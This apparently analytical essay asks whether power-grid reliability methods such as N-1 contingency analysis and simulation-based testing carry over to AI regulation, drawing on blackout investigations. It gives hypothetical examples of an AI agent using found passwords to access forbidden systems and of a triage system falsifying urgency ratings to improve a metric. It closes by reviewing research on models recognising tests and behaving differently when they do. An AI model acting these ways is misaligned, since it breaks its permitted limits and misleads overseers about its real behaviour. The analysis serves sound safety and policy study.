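# Where the power grid analogy fails for AI resilience regulation

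## How grid reliability is regulated and why it is proposed as a model for AI

A power grid is a network of generators, high-voltage lines and substations that supplies electricity to a whole region. In North America, the companies that run it must follow mandatory reliability standards for preparing for equipment failures, protecting control systems and responding to emergencies. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry-funded body, writes and enforces these standards. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a US government agency, approves them and can order new ones. Some writers on AI policy want a similar arrangement for companies that build advanced AI systems. Their case is mostly about institutions and politics, and it leaves open whether the grid's safety methods would work for AI. Engineers designed those methods for wires and generators,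 and AI systems differ from these in ways that may make the methods fail.

### How a grid stays up and how it fails

A grid can store very little electricity, so generators have to produce it at the moment customers use it, and operators adjust them all day to follow demand. North American grids run on alternating current at 60 cycles per second. This frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. A large swing can damage turbines, so if the frequency drops far enough, automatic equipment disconnects blocks of customers (load shedding) to protect the rest of the system.

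Operators also have little control over which route power takes. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), power divides among all available paths in inverse proportion to their impedance, which is the opposition a path offers to alternating current. Suppose two lines carry 900 megawatts from a power station to a city, and one has twice the impedance of the other. The lower-impedance line carries 600 megawatts and the other carries 300. If the lower-impedance line goes out of service, all 900 megawatts move to the other almost instantly. If that line can safely carry only 500, it heats up, stretches and sags, and may short-circuit on a tree.

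Protective relays guard lines against this kind of damage. A relay measures the voltage and current on a line, divides the voltage by the current, and disconnects ("trips") the line if the result is too low, because a low result normally means a short circuit. A badly overloaded line can produce the same low result. That happened in Ohio on the afternoon of 14 August 2003. Several lines had already failed, three of the largest because their owner, FirstEnergy, had let trees grow too close to them, and the extra flow shifted to a line called Sammis-Star. Its relay tripped the line as designed, even though there was no short circuit, and the power moved to other lines, whose relays tripped in turn. Within about seven minutes, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down, in an area of about 50 million people.

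A chain of failures like this, in which each one causes the next, is called a cascade. The Task Force concluded that nobody can stop a cascade by hand once it has started, so most of the defences have to be in place beforehand. The central one is the N-1 rule, which requires operators to run the grid so that it stays within its limits after losing any single listed component.

### Who writes and enforces the rules

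These rules were voluntary for decades. Utilities formed NERC's predecessor in 1968, after a large blackout in 1965, and relied on peer pressure for compliance. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) shows that binding rules were proposed before the 2003 blackout. A panel convened by NERC recommended them in December 1997, but bills containing the industry's preferred text then failed in Congress for several years.

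The blackout increased political support for mandatory reliability standards. NERC found seven violations of its own standards leading up to the blackout but had no power to punish any of them. The Task Force's most important recommendation, out of 46, was to make the standards mandatory and enforceable. Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, using the industry's draft almost word for word. FERC certified NERC as the enforcing body in 2006 and later approved a first set of 83 standards.

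A new standard begins with an order from FERC, or with a request from NERC staff or an outside party. As FERC describes the process, a team of experts drafts the text in open meetings, and ten groups representing the industry and its larger customers vote on it. If a supermajority approves, the draft goes to NERC's board and then to FERC. It becomes binding in the United States only if FERC approves it. Householders can comment but cannot vote. FERC also has limited control over the drafting. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, notes that FERC can order NERC to propose a standard on a given matter but cannot impose consequences if NERC's response is inadequate.

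According to FERC's *ERO Enterprise Map by region*, six regional bodies handle enforcement, auditing companies and investigating disturbances in their areas. The maximum penalty in 2025 was $1,584,648 per violation per day, according to First and Faugust.

Between them, NERC and FERC use eight main tools:

- Contingency planning: planners list specified failures, called contingencies, such as the loss of one line or generator, and prepare the grid to withstand them.
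- Performance tests: engineers check, mostly by simulation, that the grid stays within set limits when those failures occur.
- Registration: NERC keeps a register of the companies that own, operate or use the high-voltage grid, and each company's function determines which standards it must follow.
- Reserves: operators keep capacity ready to replace a component that fails.
- Change control: companies record, test, approve and, if necessary, reverse changes to their systems, a discipline that the *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) traces to NERC's security standards.
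- Security rules: 13 standards set a minimum level of cyber protection, and a further one covers physical attacks on critical sites.
- Load shedding: operators or automatic devices deliberately disconnect some customers to stop a wider collapse.
- Event investigation: FERC and NERC reconstruct major disturbances, look for root causes and recommend changes to the standards.

### The proposal to copy the arrangement

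In a 2024 article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), cyber policy adviser Christopher Covino called this system "a good model for AI". He proposed that Congress have an industry body write and enforce standards for AI developers, and create or designate a technically competent government agency to oversee that body. He thought the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, could grow into the industry body.

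Part of Covino's argument is about who is held responsible. In May 2024 the US Senate published a roadmap for AI policy that encouraged rules for deployers (organisations that use AI, such as banks and hospitals) but included little for developers. Covino compares this to regulating drivers but not carmakers. He also cites the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that led to mass flight cancellations at Delta in the summer of 2024. Delta faced investigations and lawsuits, while he expected CrowdStrike to escape consequences. On the grid, by contrast, a hospital keeps backup generators, but its electricity suppliers have duties too.

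Covino also considered what could pass Congress. He regarded voluntary pledges and government purchasing rules as insufficient, but he thought a conventional regulator had no chance there. In California, industry opposition had forced drastic changes to SB-1047, a bill that originally created a state division to set standards for developers. Self-regulation under government oversight looked more promising to him because Republicans had sponsored, and industry had supported, a similar scheme for cybersecurity at water utilities. The politics have since moved in his direction. In 2026, companies and officials floated an AI standards body, although it was modeled on finance rather than the grid.

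He accepts that critics will have valid concerns about companies policing themselves, regulatory capture (the regulated industry gaining control of its regulator) and lax standards. To address them, he proposes strong government oversight with a formal role for civil society. He also concedes that the grid's system took decades to evolve and that nobody was ready to adopt an AI version when he was writing.

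Macey, Welton and Wiseman (2024) argue in *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* that self-regulation works when an industry has the expertise, has reason to police itself and wants roughly what the public wants. Utilities once met these conditions. They could recover reliability spending from their customers with a profit on top, and they had reason to watch their neighbours, because a neighbour's failure could black out their own territory. The paper argues that competition and the shift to renewable power have since weakened these conditions, and that NERC's structure favours incumbents. *The Key to Electric Grid Reliability* (2025) also argues that large established companies dominate NERC, and recommends stronger FERC oversight.

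AI developers plainly have the expertise to police each other, but their reason to do so looks weaker than the utilities' was, because one developer's failure does not normally knock out a rival's service and may even send it customers. Competition also discourages investment in safety. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, observes that a company that invests more in safety releases its models later and loses business, and he concludes that membership of any body through which developers regulate each other has to be compulsory.

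Even if Congress solved these problems and set up a well-governed AI version of NERC, that body would still need something to put in its standards. Covino's reasons concern who should write rules and who should obey them, so they would hold even if none of the grid's technical tools worked on AI. Other writers admire the tools themselves. *Assured autonomy* (2025), for instance, presents the grid as the sector that already has the discipline autonomous AI needs, with standards that require set performance under defined classes of adverse events. Those classes are much easier to define for some AI failures than for others.

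### Three kinds of AI failure

In a service outage, an AI system stops responding. For example, a customer opens a shop's chat assistant and gets an error message. This is the AI failure most like a blackout, and everyone involved can see that it has happened.

In a behavioural error, the system keeps responding but its output or action is wrong. For example, a translation app might render "take twice a day" as "take every two days". Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, describes a longer-running error at a lender that moves into a new group of customers. Its credit-scoring model still scores every application on time, but the scores fit the new group less and less well. A monitor that only checks whether the service is up reports no problem, though the service is what Shelby calls "continuously available and continuously wrong". Grids can also malfunction while running, for example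 when voltage sags, but a voltmeter shows the sag, and engineers have agreed what the reading should be. There is no equivalent meter for whether a credit score or a translation is right.

An AI system's conduct is misaligned when it pursues a goal that its developer and user did not authorise. For example, an AI agent asked to tidy a shared folder might also copy the passwords it finds there to get into systems it has no permission to use. From the outside, this can look like a behavioural error. The difference matters because a system pursuing a goal may work around an obstacle, unlike one that has simply made a mistake. A power transformer has no goals, so the closest equivalent on the grid is a human saboteur.

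### Four assumptions and three verdicts

The grid's tools lean on four facts about the grid, and each is an assumption that AI may or may not satisfy.

Because the grid's physics is known, engineers can calculate in advance where power will go if a line fails, as in the two-line example above. Nobody has a similar equation for how a language model will reply to a new request, and Shelby points out that the same input may not produce the same output twice. The grid calculations work well near normal operation but less well during a collapse. When the Task Force finished its report, its simulation of the 2003 cascade had reached only 16:10:40, with much of the collapse still to come, and the investigators doubted that anyone would ever completely prove what happened after that.

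Planners can list the grid's components. In 2004 the grid had over 200,000 miles of line at 230,000 volts and above, but planners could still record each line as in service or out. AI providers and data centres could be listed in the same way, but it is much less clear how to list the unusual requests that lead an AI model to give a harmful answer.

North America has three large grids, joined by only a few direct-current links, and the 2003 blackout stayed inside one of them. Dependence on AI is not divided this way. *SoK* (2026) warns that when several infrastructure operators build on the same AI model, one compromise at the source can reach all of them at once, although it also notes that empirical evidence is sparse. That would be a common-cause failure, in which several components fail from one shared cause, and it need not involve a cascade, in which failure spreads from one component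 to the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that failures which coincide do not by themselves show that one spread to the next. Isolating two hospitals from each other therefore does not help if both have already failed from the same cause.

Finally, the grid changes slowly. Lines and transformers stay in place for decades, so a study of them remains valid for some time. An AI provider can replace the model behind a service without any action by the customer, and Shelby lists such replacements among the causes of unnoticed decline. This contrast is also shrinking a little as the grid changes. NERC's register usually held 1,200 to 1,400 companies, but First and Faugust report that it recently jumped to more than 1,800 after FERC pushed to register the owners and operators of equipment such as wind and solar plants.

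Judging a grid tool means identifying the assumption it depends on and checking that assumption separately for service outages, behavioural errors and misaligned conduct. A combined check would hide the common case in which a tool handles outages well but does nothing for the other two. A tool carries over if regulators can use it for AI unchanged, and carries over in part if it works only after redesign or only for some failures. It does not carry over if its assumption is false for AI and this makes the tool unusable.

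A hospital might use one AI provider to write triage notes, the short summaries that help emergency staff decide whom to see first. The relevant grid tool is reserves, and the obvious example to copy is Covino's backup generator. A reserve works only if the components it backs up can be listed and, in particular, if someone notices when one of them fails.

If the provider goes down, no notes appear, so staff notice at once and switch to paper forms or to a second provider that does not depend on the first. This is almost the same as switching to a backup generator when the power fails.

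Now suppose the system keeps running but starts leaving blood-thinning drugs out of its notes. The screen looks normal, so nobody uses the paper forms. Before a reserve can help, the hospital has to decide in advance how many omissions count as a failure, which is the sort of threshold Shelby recommends, and then check samples of notes against patients' records. A second AI system might make the same omission.

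Misaligned conduct is harder still to handle. The system might mark patients as less urgent than they are to improve a waiting-time figure, a goal that neither the developer nor the hospital authorised. Paper forms would still get patients seen in the right order, but only after somebody noticed the false ratings, and the system's notes might be plausible enough to pass the sample checks. Reserves therefore carry over only in part. The hospital can have paper forms ready tomorrow to cover an outage, but it must build a way to detect the other two failures before the forms can help with those.

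## Listing the failures a system must withstand

Engineers use contingency analysis to find out which failures a grid must be prepared for. The procedure simulates failures one after another on a computer model. Planners use it years ahead to decide what to build, and control room operators use it all day to decide how much power the grid can safely carry.

### How contingency analysis works

The model contains the grid's lines, transformers and generators, and a forecast of demand. The software removes one component and solves for the new state of the grid. The power flowing into each substation must equal the power flowing out plus the power used there. This gives equations for each substation, which together determine every voltage and flow. The software then checks the results against each piece of equipment's limits, records any violations, puts the component back and removes the next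 one.

The city in the earlier example receives 900 megawatts over two lines, 600 on one and 300 on the other. Suppose the first line can carry 1,000 megawatts and the second 500. If the second line fails, the first can carry everything. If the first fails, all 900 megawatts move to a line that can carry only 500, so the grid already breaks the N-1 rule, even though neither line is overloaded. The operator can reduce the transfer to 500 megawatts, or the owner can build a third line. Either remedy costs money every hour, even though the failure may not happen for years.

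*Transdisciplinary electric power grid science* (Brummitt, Hines and colleagues, 2013) reports that grid operators simulate thousands of component failures every hour. Operators cannot just check the neighbours of a failed component, because voltages and currents change throughout the network and the next failure may be hundreds of miles away.

In North America, long-range grid planners must follow NERC standard TPL-001. Version 5.1 took effect on 1 July 2023, and ITC Holdings (2025), a transmission company, still cited it in its July 2025 planning criteria. NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements*, the text of the standard, sorts failures into eight categories. The table's last column shows whether a plan may rely on deliberately disconnecting customers, in addition to those who lose power because the failed equipment supplied them.

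| Category | What fails | May the plan disconnect other customers? |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | Nothing | No |
| P1 | One generator, line, transformer or voltage-control device | Generally no |
| P2 | A line section opens without a fault, or a fault occurs in certain substation equipment | Depends on the equipment and voltage |
| P3 | A generator and then, after operators adjust the grid, another component | Generally no |
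| P4 | A component develops a fault and the circuit breaker that should isolate it sticks | Mostly no at the highest voltages, yes at lower ones |
| P5 | A component develops a fault and protection equipment with no backup fails to act | No at the highest voltages, yes at lower ones |
| P6 | Two lines, transformers or similar components, with adjustments in between | Yes |
| P7 | Two neighbouring lines on the same towers, or both halves of a direct-current link | Yes |

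The standard goes further than the name "N-1" suggests, since five of the categories involve more than one failure. In all of them the simulated grid has to stay stable and within its limits, without a cascade. If it does not, the company must write a plan to correct the problem. Planners need to simulate only the events in each category that they expect to be most severe, and they keep a written rationale for their selection.

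A further list covers extreme events, such as a wildfire, a successful cyberattack, or a design problem that shuts down similar nuclear plants. Companies must study the ones they expect to be worst, but if a simulation ends in a cascade, they only have to evaluate possible remedies. The simulation may also be unreliable. ITC Holdings (2023) says in its criteria for lower-voltage lines that simulating a cascade accurately is "extremely difficult", and it treats three or more trips after the initial failure as a sign of one.

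### Why planners cannot check every combination

Suppose a grid has 10,000 components and a computer needs 10 milliseconds to check each combination of failures. Checking the loss of each component alone takes 100 seconds. There are about 50 million pairs of components (10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2), and checking them all takes about 6 days. There are about 167 billion triples (10,000 × 9,999 × 9,998 ÷ 6), and checking them all takes about 53 years.

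A thousand computers working in parallel could finish the triples in under three weeks, but sets of four would take them more than a century. Planners therefore have to leave out most combinations, and they need a good reason to think the omitted ones matter less.

Simultaneous failures should be rare if components fail independently. If each component has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being out of service at a given moment, then the chance that three particular components are all out is one in a billion. But failures in a cascade are not independent, so the chance of losing all three can be far higher.

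### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost power, some for as long as 16 hours, according to *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's summary of the March 2026 final report by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes it as the first blackout in continental Europe's shared grid in which rising voltage accompanied a cascade of generator disconnections.

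Voltage on an alternating-current grid depends on reactive power, which moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Equipment raises the voltage when it produces reactive power and lowers it when it absorbs reactive power. Long lines produce reactive power when lightly loaded, so voltage tends to rise as their load falls. Operators can limit the rise by having generators absorb reactive power or by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that do the same.

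Spain did not have enough effective voltage control that day. Its renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so a solar farm that cut its output also absorbed less, even if the voltage was already too high. Conventional power stations were supposed to respond to the voltage itself, but the investigators found that several large ones fell short of their targets.

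Also, few of them were running. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) found that fewer voltage-controlling units were scheduled that day than on any other day of 2025. Iberdrola and Endesa, two power companies with an interest in how the blackout was explained, sponsored that review. But Gouverneur's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a presentation of the official investigation's factual report, also describes an unavailable generator in Andalusia. Another unit replaced it overnight, and in the morning the Spanish operator decided that no replacement was needed for the rest of the day.

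Between 12:03 and 12:22, power and voltage oscillated in two episodes. Spanish and French operators damped the oscillations by reconnecting lines and reducing exports, but this also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. During the oscillations, operators had disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage was dropping too low. By 12:32 only about 58% of reactor capacity was connected, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), and staff had to switch the rest by hand.

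The collapse then took less than 90 seconds:

- 12:32:00: Voltages began to rise. Large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts and absorbed less reactive power as a result. Some small rooftop solar systems also disconnected.
- 12:32:57: A transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, taking 355 megawatts of generation with it.
- 12:33:16: Solar plants connected to two substations near Badajoz disconnected, removing another 727 megawatts.
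- 12:33:17 to 12:33:18: Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnected, removing a further 928 megawatts.
- 12:33:19: Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe's grid.
- 12:33:21: The alternating-current lines to France disconnected.
- 12:33:24: The direct-current link to France, the last connection, stopped carrying power.

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power. This raised the voltage further and pushed more plants past the threshold at which their protection equipment switched them off.

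Load shedding started automatically and worked as designed, but only falling frequency triggers it. In Spain, high voltage was causing generators to disconnect, and the frequency fell only after many had disconnected. EPRI adds that disconnecting customers can make high voltage worse. The investigators' simulations showed that a larger margin of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

### What the failure list missed

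The blackout shows that the N-1 rule missed something only if the grid was complying with it that morning. Otherwise, it just shows that breaking the rule is dangerous. Compliance is plausible, but only two sources support it. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that the grid had been N-1 secure in all the operators' coordination calculations. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) attributes the collapse to several factors that together went beyond the N-1 criterion, but Red Eléctrica runs the Spanish grid and has reason to prefer that explanation. ENTSO-E's presentation of the final report does not mention the rule.

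Even a correct N-1 calculation would have had a serious weakness. Red Eléctrica (2025) says its planning calculations always assumed that generators met the technical rules. The loss of one transformer carrying 355 megawatts looks like an ordinary P1 event. The grid could easily survive this loss in a simulation where power stations control voltage properly and stay connected as the rules require, but some of the real power stations did not follow those rules.

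Engineers call this kind of defect a hidden failure, meaning a fault in protection equipment that has no effect until a disturbance makes the equipment act. The investigators found that many protection settings in Spain differed from the requirements or from what the grid needed. Some plants disconnected at too low a voltage, and some without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass, yet a planner's list would have shown each of them as a healthy generator. Digital Substation reports that at least ten disconnections broke the applicable requirements.

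NERC's P5 category covers one kind of hidden failure, in which protection equipment with no backup fails to act. Companies had until 1 July 2025, two years after the standard took effect, to write plans for correcting such weaknesses, according to Texas RE (2024), one of NERC's regional bodies. The Spanish equipment instead acted too readily. NERC's standard requires planners to simulate the loss of anything that protection equipment would disconnect, which could include generators that trip on high voltage, but the generator trips it spells out are all caused by low voltage.

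The limits used to judge the grid's condition were also a problem. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts, the same level above which some generators were allowed to disconnect. Gouverneur reports that the Granada transformer disconnected when its high-voltage side was at only 417.9 kilovolts, below even the 420-kilovolt limit used elsewhere in Europe. An extract from the final report, republished as *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), shows that Spain's voltage was more than 10% above its nominal level for 16 seconds. Europe's incident scale counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, so Spain had no high-voltage violation under that scale that day, even though high voltage caused the blackout.

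Speed was also a problem. EPRI notes that control-room tools typically repeat their contingency analysis every 5 or 10 minutes, and that rapid switching can make the results outdated. Operators in Spain made more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. Once the Granada transformer disconnected, they had 22 seconds before the peninsula began to fall out of step.

Blackouts this large are rare, but much more common than they would be if components failed independently. Statisticians call this distribution of sizes heavy-tailed. For example, if the chance of a blackout exceeding a given size halves whenever the size doubles, a blackout ten times larger is ten times rarer. The largest blackouts then contribute about as much to the total expected harm as the small ones do, so a planner who leaves them out because they are rare misses a large share of the harm.

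Brummitt and colleagues conclude from earlier work on series of blackouts that preventing small blackouts can make large ones more likely. They also note that economic pressure can quickly use up any capacity added as a safety margin, and that even the best models include only some of the ways a blackout can spread. The grid's list is still useful because it forces companies to fix many ordinary weaknesses, but it cannot show that a grid is safe from failures that are not on it.

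### Which AI failures can go on a list

The procedure suits AI service outages well. Suppose a hospital group uses three AI providers, six models and four cloud regions (groups of data centres run by a cloud company). These 13 components could fail one at a time, in 78 possible pairs or in 286 possible triples, which is few enough for the group to check every case. For each case, staff ask which services would stop and whether the remaining ones could take over the work.

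The hard part is predicting where an AI provider's requests would go if it failed. On a grid, physics determines how power redistributes after a failure. When an AI provider goes down, its customers' contracts, software settings and hurried decisions determine which rival receives the requests, and that rival may not have the capacity to handle them. The hospital group can plan its own switch to another provider, but it cannot calculate what thousands of other customers will do at the same moment.

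When the failure is a behavioural error, the procedure has no failed component to remove. When the triage system described earlier leaves blood-thinning drugs out of its notes, every server and model is still running. Something in the input triggers the error, and there are far more possible inputs than components. Even a form with 40 yes-or-no boxes has about 1.1 trillion combinations of answers. Checking them all at 10 milliseconds each would take almost 350 years, and free text allows vastly more variety.

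Grid planners cannot check every combination of three failures, but they can use physics to judge which lines share load and which are too far apart to affect each other much. This gives them grounds for leaving cases out. Nobody has a comparable theory showing that a language model that handles one description of a patient will also handle a slightly different one. Testers can sample cases, but they have no such grounds for ruling out the rest.

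Misaligned conduct is no easier to list, since a system pursuing its own goal might behave well in every case it recognises as a test. Regulators can therefore use contingency analysis for outages, but they need another starting point for failures in which the system keeps running.

*Assured autonomy* is more optimistic about using this discipline for AI agents, AI systems that take actions such as placing orders or routing vehicles. It argues that the more freedom an agent has, the more formal structure it needs. It recommends that designers set hard limits on the agent's actions, test its decisions against the worst conditions they consider possible, and link each warning signal to a prearranged response and a named person.

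This approach lists unsafe actions rather than the endless triggers that could lead to them. Suppose an AI agent orders drugs for a hospital. Separate software can block any order that exceeds the budget or the storeroom's space, whatever led the agent to propose it. The list of limits is short, and the hospital can test that the software enforces each one. The paper's case is strong for agents that work within numerical limits like these.

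Such checks are much weaker when no simple rule separates a safe action from an unsafe one. An order for the wrong drug would pass limits on quantity and price if both were within the permitted range. The paper similarly distinguishes structural constraints, such as capacity, from semantic constraints, which concern the content of an output. It also warns that an instruction in a prompt is not an enforceable constraint, and that today's language models are poorly suited to controlling critical operations by themselves. Its own proposal is conceptual, and its stress tests cover only the conditions that designers choose to include, so someone still has to decide which failures to list.

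### Substitutes for a complete list

The simplest substitute is a standard list of service losses. A regulator could require every hospital or bank to show what it would do if its main AI provider, cloud region or model became unavailable. This would identify organisations that have no alternative. But if the regulator treated the list as complete, an organisation could pass every item while its AI system was available but giving wrong answers.

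A regulator could also build a list of scenarios from past incidents, including behavioural errors. *Assured autonomy* mentions a recall of Waymo's driverless cars, disclosed in December 2025, over a software problem that could make them pass stopped school buses. A regulator could turn that problem into a test for every manufacturer. NERC's list of extreme events similarly includes events suggested by operating experience.

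How much such a list covers depends on how broadly its writers interpret each incident. A test with a stopped school bus may not show how a car responds to children getting out of an ordinary van. The Iberian blackout shows the same difficulty on the grid. ENTSO-E called it the first of its kind, yet Power Magazine reports that the investigators found its root causes remarkably similar to those of a 2024 incident in south-east Europe. Balkan Green Energy News later reported that ENTSO-E's investigation of a blackout in North Macedonia had also identified overvoltage as the cause. A list can include a past event and still miss the next one with similar causes. Developers can also fix the listed scenarios one by one, so a perfect score may be weak evidence of how a system handles other scenarios.

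System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed, starts with the outcomes to avoid. For the hospital's triage system, one such outcome is that an urgent patient waits too long and dies. The analysts then draw a diagram of who or what controls the process. Here, the AI system writes a note, a nurse uses it to set the order of patients, and a doctor sees them in that order. For each action, the analysts ask whether it could be dangerous if the action is missing, if it happens at all, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it stops too soon or lasts too long. Finally, they work out how each dangerous case could arise and what would prevent it.

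In this example the analysts would find that a note without a drug warning is dangerous, whether the cause is a software bug, an unusual phrase or a goal nobody authorised. They could then require the nurse to check the patient's medication record separately. The method works even when no component has broken, so it suits behavioural errors better than contingency analysis does. It might also have helped in Spain. Disconnecting a generator normally protects it, but an analyst who asked when this action could be dangerous might have noticed that it raises the voltage for every other generator, although this is easier to see after the blackout than it was before.

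STPA can miss the effects of anything analysts leave out of the diagram. Spain's grid operators could neither see nor control most rooftop solar systems, and an analysis that omitted those systems would have missed their effect. STPA also doesn't estimate how likely each danger is. A safeguard that looks sound in the analysis may still fail in use; for example, a nurse who has read hundreds of accurate notes may stop checking the medication record.

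An AI regulator could require all three substitutes, since each misses different failures, but the list would still be incomplete. The regulator could also borrow a modest rule from NERC, which makes planners keep a written rationale for the contingencies they select. It could require AI companies to record which dangerous outcomes they considered but decided not to analyse, and why. After an incident, investigators could then tell whether the company had considered the failure and set it aside or had never thought of it.

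## Testing whether a system will behave as required

After planners list the failures a grid must withstand, engineers check that it would withstand them. They do this mostly by simulation, because they cannot disconnect a major line on a hot afternoon to see what happens. Regulators accept the results as evidence, and they have good reason to, because power flows follow known equations and engineers keep comparing their models with recordings of real disturbances.

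### Why a simulation counts as evidence

The basic equation is the balance that contingency analysis solves at every substation: power generated minus power used equals power leaving on the lines. The flow on a high-voltage line depends on the voltage at each end, the line's reactance (the main part of its impedance) and the phase angle, which measures how far the alternating cycle at one end runs ahead of the cycle at the other. If we ignore small losses, the balance at substation i, with lines to other substations j, is:

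Pᵢ = Σⱼ (Vᵢ × Vⱼ ÷ Xᵢⱼ) × sin(θᵢ − θⱼ)

P is the power generated minus the power used, V is voltage, X is reactance, θ is the phase angle, and Σ means adding up all the lines. Suppose a line has 345 kilovolts at both ends and a reactance of 50 ohms. If the phase angle at one end is 10 degrees ahead of the other, the line carries 345 × 345 ÷ 50 × sin 10°, or about 413 megawatts. At 20 degrees, it carries about 814 megawatts. An engineer can calculate this before the line is built and check it with a meter afterward.

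Simulating the seconds after a fault requires additional equations that model how generators, motors and controls react, and these models can be wrong. On 10 August 1996, power oscillations grew until the grid of western North America split into separate parts. When engineers simulated the event with the standard models, the oscillations died away. The simulation matched the recordings only after the engineers corrected the models.

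Checks of this kind are now compulsory. FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) distinguishes verification, which means confirming from documents that a model's structure and settings match the equipment, from validation, which means comparing the model's results with measurements. One of the approved standards requires planners to compare their grid model with the grid's actual behaviour at least every 24 months, both in steady conditions and during a disturbance.

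A developer knows every number in a language model's equations, but can find out how the model will reply to a request only by running it on that request. The power grid's method of proving behaviour by simulation therefore does not carry over to behavioural errors or misaligned conduct. For failures other than outages, a regulator can only test samples of the model's behaviour. Outages are easier to test, because a hospital can switch off its AI provider for an hour in a rehearsal and watch what happens.

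### What a sample of tests can show

Suppose a tester does n independent runs of a system and sees no failures. If the true chance of failure per run is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester finds the value of p that makes this chance 5%, because any higher failure rate would make a run of no failures even less likely.

Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After n runs without a failure, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

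Testing is quite practical for modest targets. A hospital that checks 3,000 triage notes and finds no missing drug warnings can put the rate of such omissions below one in 1,000. A system that millions of people use needs far more testing. Showing that it fails less than once in a million uses takes 3 million runs without a failure, and if people use it a billion times a day, that rate still allows up to 1,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 3 billion runs without a failure.

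A computer can produce 3 million replies fairly quickly, but someone has to judge them. At one minute each, that would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years for one full-time employee. A second AI model could judge them instead, but if it missed half of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would double.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined this problem for aircraft software, with targets as strict as one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running in parallel.

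Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. Testers can track how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, then extrapolate the trend, but at such low failure rates it takes far too long to collect enough failures. Engineers can also have several teams write the same program separately, then use the output that most versions produce. The calculated failure rate is tiny if the versions fail independently, but confirming that they do would also take an impractical amount of testing. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing cannot measure whether such software is safe enough, not that the software is unsafe. Aviation regulators therefore also examine how developers wrote and reviewed the code.

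Most AI systems do not need to be that reliable, and an AI test can take seconds, while a flight takes hours. So for AI, running enough tests is often easier than meeting the three conditions the bound depends on.

The test inputs have to resemble real use. Suppose one patient in 10,000 has the unusual wording in their records that makes the triage system omit a drug. A random sample of 3,000 patients then has a 74% chance of including no such patient. The bound of one in 1,000 would still be correct for that hospital, but a clinic whose staff routinely use the wording would see far more omissions. Inputs sampled from ordinary use also don't resemble those of malicious users, who search for inputs that cause failures.

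The system also has to stay the same, because the count of clean runs goes back to zero if the provider replaces the model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that some of an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

Finally, the system has to behave the same way in a test as in use. Testers can assume this of an electrical transformer, but there is a good deal of evidence that they can't assume it of a language model.

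### When a model can recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes two early cases involving Anthropic's models. While retrieving information from a text, Claude 3 Opus reasoned without prompting that it was being tested. When shown transcripts of tests for misaligned conduct, Claude Sonnet 3.7 often identified exactly what the tests were for.

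*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use by asking them to sort records of both. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92.

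Developers report similar findings in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's tests. In the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reported that about 13% of transcripts from its automated behavioural tests included a remark by the model about being tested.

Counting a model's unprompted remarks about being tested is a poor way to measure how often it recognises tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK government's AI Security Institute. When testers asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 45.5% of the time. Yet unprompted remarks fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A tester who counted only the remarks would have concluded that awareness was declining. The detection rates can also mislead, because a model that called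 every conversation a test would score 100%.

There are signs that models behave differently when they recognise a test. The same paper describes work by Schoen and colleagues (2025), who added thoughts about being tested to models' written reasoning, or removed them. This changed how often the models took covert actions, meaning actions hidden from the people overseeing them. The paper also cites findings that models which mention the test often behave more safely, and that knowledge of evaluations picked up in training may make a model behave more safely even when it does not mention the test. This could happen without any plotting if the model has simply learned to be careful in situations that look like tests. Either way, 3 million clean runs in conversations the model takes for tests are weak evidence of how it will behave in conversations it takes for real.

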